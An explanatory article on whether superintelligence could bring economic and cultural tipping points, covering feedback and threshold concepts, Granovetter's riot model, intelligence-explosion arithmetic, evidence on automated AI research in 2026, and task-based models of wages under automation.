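# Sudden economic and cultural change from superintelligence, and how prepared societies are

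## What makes a change a tipping point?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, or large human organisations, in nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect that superintelligence, or even progress towards it, would change economies and cultures abruptly and leave governments, courts, schools and firms too little time to adjust. Others expect AI to spread much as electricity and computing did, with large effects that institutions eventually absorb.

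No developer had shown a superintelligent system by late 2026, but AI was already doing work that until recently had required specialists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists examples including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The most demanding of these tasks still required a great deal of computing power.

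Whether such progress could lead to a tipping point depends on what the term means, and researchers disagree about that. Van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, traced the oldest use they could find to studies of racial segregation. They considered the later mathematical definitions too narrow and wanted to keep the loose original sense, in which runaway change beyond a threshold carries a system to a new state. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. It counts a change in which one of these is weak or absent as an important transition, but not as a tipping point in the strict sense. An earlier definition, in *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), requires change that perpetuates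 itself beyond a threshold, but allows for tipping points that people can reverse.

The strict definition is more useful for AI because much of the dispute is about whether a society could stop or undo the change once it was under way. It excludes changes that are only fast, large or irreversible. Toy sales rise very fast every December and drop in January, but the calendar drives them, and the rise does not cause a further rise. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, which is a large change, but it crosses no threshold. A fire that destroys the only copy of a manuscript does irreversible damage, but the damage does not spread.

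Change past a tipping point can also be slow. Ice sheets take millennia to collapse, but Abrams and colleagues call this abrupt because the ice took much longer to form. How many years a change would take therefore doesn't determine whether it has a tipping point.

### Feedback, thresholds and hysteresis

A feedback loop is a process whose result strengthens its own cause (positive feedback) or weakens it (negative feedback). An example of positive feedback is a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. The amplifier makes that sound louder and the microphone picks it up again, until it becomes a squeal. Negative feedback occurs when demand for a product exceeds supply and the price rises, so some buyers drop out, which reduces demand. "Positive" means only that the loop amplifies, and the outcome may be good or bad.

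Positive feedback alone does not make a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues express the condition through the loop gain, *g*, which measures how much of a change comes back after one trip around the loop:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If an initial change of one unit enters a loop with a gain of 0.5, the loop adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total settles at two units. With a gain of 0.9, the change is amplified much more but still levels off, at ten units. With a gain of 1.1, each addition is a tenth larger than the one before, and after fifty rounds the newest addition alone is about 117 times the original change. Many arguments about AI rely on a loop, such as AI that helps to build better AI, or profits that pay for more computer chips, but we need an estimate of the loop's gain to judge whether the change would level off or keep growing.

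Even a gain above one does not last forever. Lenton and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, which grows by itself until few people are left to infect.

A threshold is the level at which the balance between the two kinds of feedback changes. When someone tips a chair back slightly, gravity pulls it upright again, but past the balance point gravity pulls it to the floor. In real systems, the threshold is rarely a single number. Abrams and colleagues note that the stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on at least four things (temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation), so the critical level of each depends on the others. If AI has a comparable threshold in the economy, it would presumably depend on prices, laws and public trust as well as on AI's capabilities, so no single test score would mark it.

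Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not undo it. Water can cool below 0 °C before it freezes, but the ice does not melt until it warms to 0 °C. Economists apply the idea to unemployment, which may stay high after the recession that caused it has ended. Hysteresis would mean that a government could restrict an AI system and still not get back the jobs, skills or habits that the system had displaced.

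Lenton and colleagues also describe "rate-induced" tipping, in which a system fails under pressure it could have coped with had the pressure risen more slowly. Their example is the electricity grid. Controllers switch on power stations as demand grows, which is a form of negative feedback, but if demand rises faster than they expected, it can cause a blackout even though a slower rise to the same level would not have. This kind of tipping comes closest to what people fear when they say that AI might outrun institutions. A country that could absorb the technology over thirty years might fail to absorb it in three.

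### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of how a threshold can work among people who watch one another. He took the idea from Thomas Schelling, who studied residential segregation by asking how many neighbours of a person's own colour had to leave before that person left too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter extended the idea to any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already chosen, including strikes, voting, migration and the adoption of new products.

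His main example is a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks in that person's view. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80 or 90 others.

A crowd of 100 people in a square could have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they join in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

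If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold in the crowd rises from 49.50 to 49.51. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

The mathematics behind this is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

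r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, the number of people willing to join is always one more than the number who have joined, so the process never stops early. In the altered crowd the two numbers are equal at one person, and everything halts there.

A crowd with evenly spaced thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution, in which the average person joins after 25 others. He kept that average fixed and varied only the spread of thresholds around it. As the spread grew, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically but found no obvious sociological reason for it, and an observer who knew only the crowd's average threshold would have had little chance of predicting it.

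Two societies can therefore hold almost the same opinions on average and still behave very differently. It is just as risky to infer people's opinions from their behavior. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although the crowds differ by a single person. Similarly, a survey of how much the average person trusts or fears AI would be a weak guide to whether people will adopt it, or turn against it, all at once.

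The model leaves out a lot, and Granovetter tested some of the omissions himself. He ran simulations in which friends influence people more than strangers do, and under most of the friendship patterns he tried, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large city where the thresholds are evenly spread, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same population.

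The extreme sensitivity of the 100-person example depends partly on the assumption that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave makes the model's outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so more predictable. This may be because someone who acts on a whim can fill the gap left by the missing person. The simple model also doesn't let people leave the riot once they have joined, so it explains how a change feeds itself past a threshold but assumes persistence, the third property in the strict definition. Experiments on social norms provide better evidence of how real groups behave.

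### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea that technology might bring human affairs to a breaking point is older than most AI research. An early version appears in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who had helped develop the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, not quoting it, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines.

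In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought humanity's survival depended on building the first such machine early. His argument describes a positive feedback loop, but it does not establish that each improvement would lead to a larger one, since improvements might become harder to find.

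The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Before then, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only an excess of new technology that people could not properly absorb.

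In mathematics, a growing quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite in a finite time. Exponential growth never gets there, because the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth produces a true singularity, although people now use the word for any very fast takeoff. They add that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

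*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that societies eventually learned to govern, such as writing, the printing press, nuclear weapons and the internet. This is a fair objection to Vinge's term "singularity", but a weaker one to the idea of a tipping point, because a change can feed itself, cross a threshold and prove very hard to reverse even if institutions catch up with it a generation later.

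### Four separate claims

Von Neumann's remark concerned human affairs, Good's argument concerned machines, and Vinge treated a break in the one as the cause of a break in the other. Present-day discussion often runs them together as well. At least four claims are involved:

1. AI abilities jump, so that systems go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time.
2. An economy crosses a threshold, after which growth, wages or automation follow a different path.
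3. Beliefs and norms flip, so that what most people accept or refuse changes quickly.
4. Institutions cannot respond in time, so that laws, schools, safety nets and regulators fall behind what the technology does.

Abilities could jump without the other three things happening. A laboratory might build a system that outperforms every human expert but costs so much to run, or is so tightly restricted, that few people use it. The system would barely affect the economy, and regulators would have time to study it before it spread.

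Genewein and colleagues describe "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten. This could happen even if the best systems stopped improving. But a steady fall in cost has no threshold, so it is not by itself a tipping point. A tipping point would also need a self-reinforcing step, such as income from automated work paying for more automation.

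Beliefs can change before the technology does, and people acting on them can cause sudden social change. In a bank run, for example, if enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people would cause by acting on the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not superintelligence had arrived and even if the expectation was false.

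Finally, institutions can fail without any sudden event. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, until companies and states no longer depend on people. No single step looks like an emergency, so none prompts a response. Jedlička objects that these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and political resistance, which would counteract it. Those forces could make such a decline less likely, but institutions that never start to adapt can still fall too far behind even a slow change.

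The claims are connected. A jump in abilities would put pressure on wages, and a sudden loss of public trust could lead a government to slow the technology down, which would give its institutions more time. But evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another, and each is tested differently. Makrehchi proposes several tests that fit this division well. One is whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, which bears on abilities. Others are whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, and whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. A country's institutions could be overwhelmed even if AI systems were not improving their own training without oversight.

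None of the claims requires everything to happen at once, either. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across different fields may be more likely than a single large step when AGI arrives. Each change could have its own threshold, or none.

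## Could AI research compress decades of change into years?

The claim that AI abilities could jump often rests on an argument about research. The world's supply of researchers grows slowly because each one takes decades to raise and train, and this limits how fast new technology appears. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this limit, because a company can copy a program in far less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They conclude that if developers keep expanding AI and nobody agrees to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a single decade is more likely than not.

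### Research effort before and after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with the thinking part of research and consider laboratory work later. Human effort on this kind of work grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI's contribution as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match it, and estimate that this number grows about 25-fold a year.

The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. The first is the falling cost of inference, which means running a trained model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. The second is the amount of hardware available for inference, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a model needs a tenth of the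 computing power it needed a year earlier, and 2.5 times as much computing power is available, companies can run 25 times as many copies of it.

This assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies of equally capable systems. They could instead run fewer, smarter ones, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would often be worth more. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

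The growth rates matter most once AI contributes as much research effort as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point "parity" and think it will likely come within two decades, perhaps much sooner. In the table, the human contribution at parity is one unit, and the human and AI contributions each grow at their own rate.

| Years from parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
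| −2 | 0.92 | 0.0016 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 25 | 26.04 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 625 | 626.08 |

In the first year after parity, total effort rises 13-fold, from 2 units to about 26. AI supplies only about 4 per cent of the total one year before parity and less than 0.2 per cent two years before, so anyone who tracked only the total would have very little warning.

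Both kinds of effort in this calculation grow at constant rates, and the total grows faster once the faster-growing kind overtakes the other. This requires no threshold or feedback loop, so under the strict definition it would be a very fast change without a tipping point.

### Why 13 times the effort gives less progress than that

Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". They also tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more effort ("fishing out"). MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard equation from growth economics:

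growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add to progress, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

With λ at 0.75, a 13-fold rise in effort makes progress about 6.8 times as fast (13^0.75), and a hundredfold rise makes it about 30 times as fast. The fishing-out effect then slows progress as technology improves, unless effort keeps growing. This is why human research effort can grow by 4 per cent a year while technology improves by only about 1.25 per cent (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4).

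A century of progress in a decade requires ten times the normal speed for ten years. In this model, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold to reach that speed, then grow by 40 per cent a year to stay there. Over the decade, effort would increase roughly 600-fold, or double about once a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year after parity, even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and other trends slow down. By their equation, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

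They therefore have a lot of room for error in the growth rate, but much less in the shape of the equation. In a footnote, they describe an alternative they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers might first take on the work that many can do at once, leaving work that has to happen in sequence, such as waiting for one experiment to finish before planning the next. In this version, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes technology grow by about 19.6 per cent a year, roughly 13 times the usual 1.5 per cent. The original equation would multiply the speed by almost 180,000 before accounting for fishing out. The alternative still just achieves a century of progress in a decade, but it ignores fishing out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that once this is included the case "no longer seems clear". Past growth can't show which version is right, because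 research effort has never risen by anything like that much.

Physical work is another constraint. Drug trials take time however many researchers analyse the results, and more thinking is of little use without laboratories to test the ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and get more out of old data. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine stood still. This is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with the past century, in which medicine changed people's lives greatly. To allow for physical constraints, they raise the required increase in AI research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That margin is an assumption, and their conclusion depends on it being large enough.

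### Software, technology and industry

AI research could also speed itself up. The fastest route would be a software loop, a version of the one Good described, in which AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for their successors. This loop needs no new chips, and there may be a lot of room for improvement, since by one rough measure language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

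A technology loop would involve research in other fields. AI could help invent better chips, which would run more AI. This loop would probably be slower than the software loop because someone has to build and test each design. Genewein and colleagues note that AI already assists with chip design, so a weak form of this loop exists.

In an industrial loop, robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, as well as power stations and chip plants. Human labour has always limited how quickly industry can expand, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit and that output might then double every few years or even every few months. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

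A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own engineers design the next photocopier a little sooner. But the feedback died away almost at once, because a photocopier speeds up only a tiny part of designing photocopiers.

Once AI has taken over the research, the software loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance. Researchers use *r* for the number of times performance doubles with each doubling of effort. In a simple model with no duplicated work, an *r* of 1.2 means that each doubling of performance takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes about 35 per cent longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of several kinds of software in which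 *r* was generally above one, but they put the chance of an accelerating software loop at about even.

While people still do much of the research, the condition is harder to meet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express it as a product:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

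Each term gives the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in what comes before it. Suppose the return to research is 1.5, but a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research effort by only 0.5 per cent. If the last term is 1, the product is 0.75, so the loop doesn't accelerate despite the high return to research. Progress continues, but its growth rate falls.

Even if AI research starts to accelerate, it may not keep accelerating, because AI may improve only part of the process. If running a system involves two equally costly steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy pays for. AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI while barely improving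 at most other work, in which case economic output would not rise as sharply as AI's abilities.

### The evidence from 2026

More recent figures give mixed support to MacAskill and Moorhouse's two main inputs. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, which fits the tenfold estimate. But competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices, and the paper's conservative estimate of the gain from better algorithms alone is about threefold. Hardware has grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

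If inference keeps its share of those chips, AI research effort would grow about tenfold a year instead of 25-fold, which is the product of the two lower-risk figures (3 and 3.3). Total effort would then rise from 2 units to about 11 in the first year after parity, and progress would be about 3.6 times as fast instead of 6.8 times. That is still a very large acceleration, so the argument does not depend on the exact figure of 25.

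The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a more direct measure of ability. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the longest ones that AI systems can generally finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which this length doubled roughly every seven months. They extrapolated that within three to six years, AI would be able to automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month. The seven-month figure describes progress up to early 2025, so it doesn't measure the pace in 2026.

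The measure also has limits. Test tasks tend to be self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose what to study, coordinate with colleagues and sometimes wait days for a result. A rising trend doesn't show its cause, either. Task length could double every few months because companies bought more chips, even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

Figures from AI companies give more direct evidence of AI automating AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) presents a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. It cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months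 earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure the share of work automated rather than the gain in speed. If the automated 26 per cent had previously taken 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require automating half of the work, and a tenfold gain would require automating 90 per cent. The share rose quickly, from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, but most of the potential acceleration lies in the tasks not yet automated.

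Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent compound to about a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, compared with about fourfold at 15 per cent.

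This is the most direct evidence against the view that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun, but it is very imprecise. It relies partly on engineers' reported gains from using AI, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets companies spend running AI models for research. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so a value that was below the threshold in September 2026 could soon rise above it.

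The paper by Hinton, Bengio and the others reaches a more dramatic result because it is about what would happen after full automation. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems, and according to the paper, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, according to Dong Jing's (董静) Chinese news report on it, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026). If returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

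The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps while people still do much of the work, whereas the five-week figure assumes that AI does all of it. The important disagreement is over whether a shortage of something else would hold research back before AI can do all the work.

The most obvious possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers would need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If the company had no more chips than before, many of them might spend their time waiting. Nobody knows how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, and a study that tried to measure this was inconclusive. Hinton and the others say that hardware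 limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

It may also be hard to tell when such a loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research, analogous to loop gain, that must exceed one for improvements to compound. The number depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. The threshold need not correspond to any particular level of ability, and a developer could cross it before progress visibly accelerated. Progress can also be very fast without crossing it, so neither an impressive new system nor a steep trend line would show whether the loop had become self-sustaining.

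### A series of changes instead of one step

The series of changes Genewein and colleagues suggest could still be extremely fast. They combine better hardware (1.5-fold a year), more investment (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (threefold) into a single growth rate for effective computing power, which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would increase it ten-billion-fold. But the resulting gain in ability is uncertain. If each new ability required several times as much computing power as the last, even exponential growth in computing power would bring only steady progress.

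There are four proposed routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up existing methods or find fundamentally new ones, AI could improve itself, or large groups of AI systems could achieve together what no single system can. These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. Superintelligence would therefore not depend on a breakthrough in self-improvement. A billion copies of a system with roughly human ability, each thinking much faster than a person, might outperform any human organisation.

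Self-improvement can take more than one form. AI systems can write better code for their successors or leave behind proofs, tools and data that later systems use, much as people learn from books. Groups of systems might also specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation. In recent history, human abilities have grown mainly through culture and the division of labour rather than genetic change, so people who look only for AI that rewrites its own code could miss other kinds of feedback.

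Each route could meet obstacles. Developers may run out of good training data or money, and research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it. Genewein and colleagues also describe an "evaluation problem". A system can improve reliably only if something can tell good results from bad ones, and it is not clear who or what could judge work that no person fully understands. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof quickly, but a new economic policy or medical treatment may take years to assess.

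This helps explain why change might come in a series of surges. The first AGI would be far better than people at many tasks and only about as good at others. Fields where AI can check its own results could change first, while those that depend on slow experiments would follow later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar pattern, with faster progress in mathematics and computational biology than in drug development or high-energy physics. Their century of progress in a decade would then consist of many separate surges, and an institution might have to respond to one before it had adapted to the last.

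## When do economic models predict a break in growth or wages?

A surge in AI research would affect most people through changes in prices, jobs and pay, which could be gradual even if the surge was sudden. Economists study these changes with models, small sets of equations that describe what firms produce, who earns the income and how much of it people save. Several recent models contain a threshold past which wages fall, growth speeds up or automation pays for its own expansion. No economy has come near full automation, so nobody can check these thresholds against history, and how believable each one is depends heavily on the assumption that creates it.

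### Tasks and substitution

Traditional growth models treat the economy as a single production function, a formula that relates output to labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). A task-based model divides work into tasks and specifies which of them machines can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the example of teaching economics, which involves recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and grading problem sets. Software that grades problem sets leaves the lecturer with the other tasks, so automation can take over many of a job's tasks before it eliminates the job.

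The results of these models depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use about 20 per cent more, it is 2. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts cashiers, whom self-checkout machines can easily replace, with pilots, who work alongside an autopilot. When a machine can easily replace people, a small improvement in it can shift a lot of work away from them, but when a job needs both, a better machine makes the person more valuable.

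If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one, labour's share of national income stays the same whatever happens to technology. Early growth models made this assumption, but it cannot explain the fall in labour's share in advanced economies since the 1980s.

The same measure applies to tasks. An airline that doubles its fleet but hires no more pilots cannot run twice as many flights. When the elasticity between tasks is below one, as Korinek and Suh generally assume, doing more of one task is worth little without the others. The tasks that still need people then become scarce and well paid. They may also hold back growth, like the "weak links" in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*.

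### One firm's decision to switch

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) ask when a cost-minimising company would give an employee's work to AI. The company replaces the employee once AI has the lower risk-adjusted cost, which includes pay or running costs as well as expected losses from errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. The same system may therefore be too risky for some companies but not others.

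AI has an unusual cost structure because the developer pays to train a system once and can spread that cost over every job the system does:

AI cost per job = training cost ÷ number of jobs + running cost + expected cost of errors

Suppose that a system for a certain kind of office job costs $10 million a year to train and update. Each job it does adds $20,000 in running costs and $15,000 in expected errors, while an employee costs $60,000, errors included. If the system does 200 jobs, each costs $85,000, so employers keep their staff. At 400 jobs the costs are equal, and at 500 jobs, the system costs $55,000 per job. Above 400, replacing employees saves money in all of these jobs at once, even though the system has not improved. Each new deployment also makes the next one cheaper, and Banerjee and Singh suggest that adoption could cascade through an industry in this way.

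The break in this example is sharp because all the jobs are identical. When tasks differ in risk, a company may keep people in some roles and use AI in others. Banerjee and Singh also assume that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the pay of more skilled people. They leave out legal and political responses, so even if AI suddenly becomes cheaper than people, redundancies need not be as sudden.

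Output might not jump even if staffing did. Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation advances continuously, firms switch to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly and people slowly. A company that switches when both options cost $60,000 per job saves nothing at first. If the cost of AI then falls by a fifth each year, the company saves $12,000 per job after one year and $21,600 after two.

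### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet is near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, is much higher. As computing improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, and people do the rest.

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable as machines produce more. But as automation continues, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually human labour is no longer scarce, and some workers have to compete with machines. From then on, workers earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

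In the simplest version of the model, one unit of capital can do as much as one unit of labour in any task that machines can do. The threshold then comes when

share of tasks that machines can do = K ÷ (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The table applies Korinek and Suh's production function to an invented economy with nine units of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

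| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 75% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

In one model, wages quadruple as machines take on the first 60 per cent of tasks. As the automated share rises from 75 to 90 per cent, wages fall back to their starting level, even though output grows by a quarter. Wages therefore collapse before full automation, when machines still cannot do a tenth of the tasks.

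The table holds capital fixed, which exaggerates the fall in wages. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra machines make human labour scarce again. With 99 units of capital instead of nine, the threshold rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the wage at 90 per cent automation is about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. To keep labour scarce, capital per worker must roughly double each time the share of tasks that need people halves.

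Whether wages can keep rising indefinitely depends on the most complex tasks people can do. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh consider such a limit because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough very complex tasks remain, but otherwise they still collapse eventually.

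Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and output and wages both grow at about the same pace as in advanced countries over the past century. Another scenario assumes full automation within 20 years, and a third within five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. Growth in these two scenarios is up to about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the five-year scenario, the collapse starts in year three, according to a summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

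In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large amount of work, but a long series of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, recover once enough capital has built up, and then grow along with output. The collapse would be a sudden break in people's lives, but not a tipping point in the strict sense, because wages recover without anyone undoing the automation.

Korinek and Suh answer the common objection that technology has always created new jobs by arguing that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging whether the answer is good enough. A machine that can do these tasks can do the new job too. This argument is convincing for work that people value only for its results, but it does not cover work that they want a human to do, such as that of a priest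 or a judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

Wages also depend on natural resources and technology. If land or minerals limit production, growth eventually stops and the outlook for wages gets worse. If AI also automates research, better technology raises the return on everything, including labour. In the economy shown in the table, an invention that doubled the output of every task would double the wage from 1 to 2, even under full automation. Korinek and Suh also find that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but that society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

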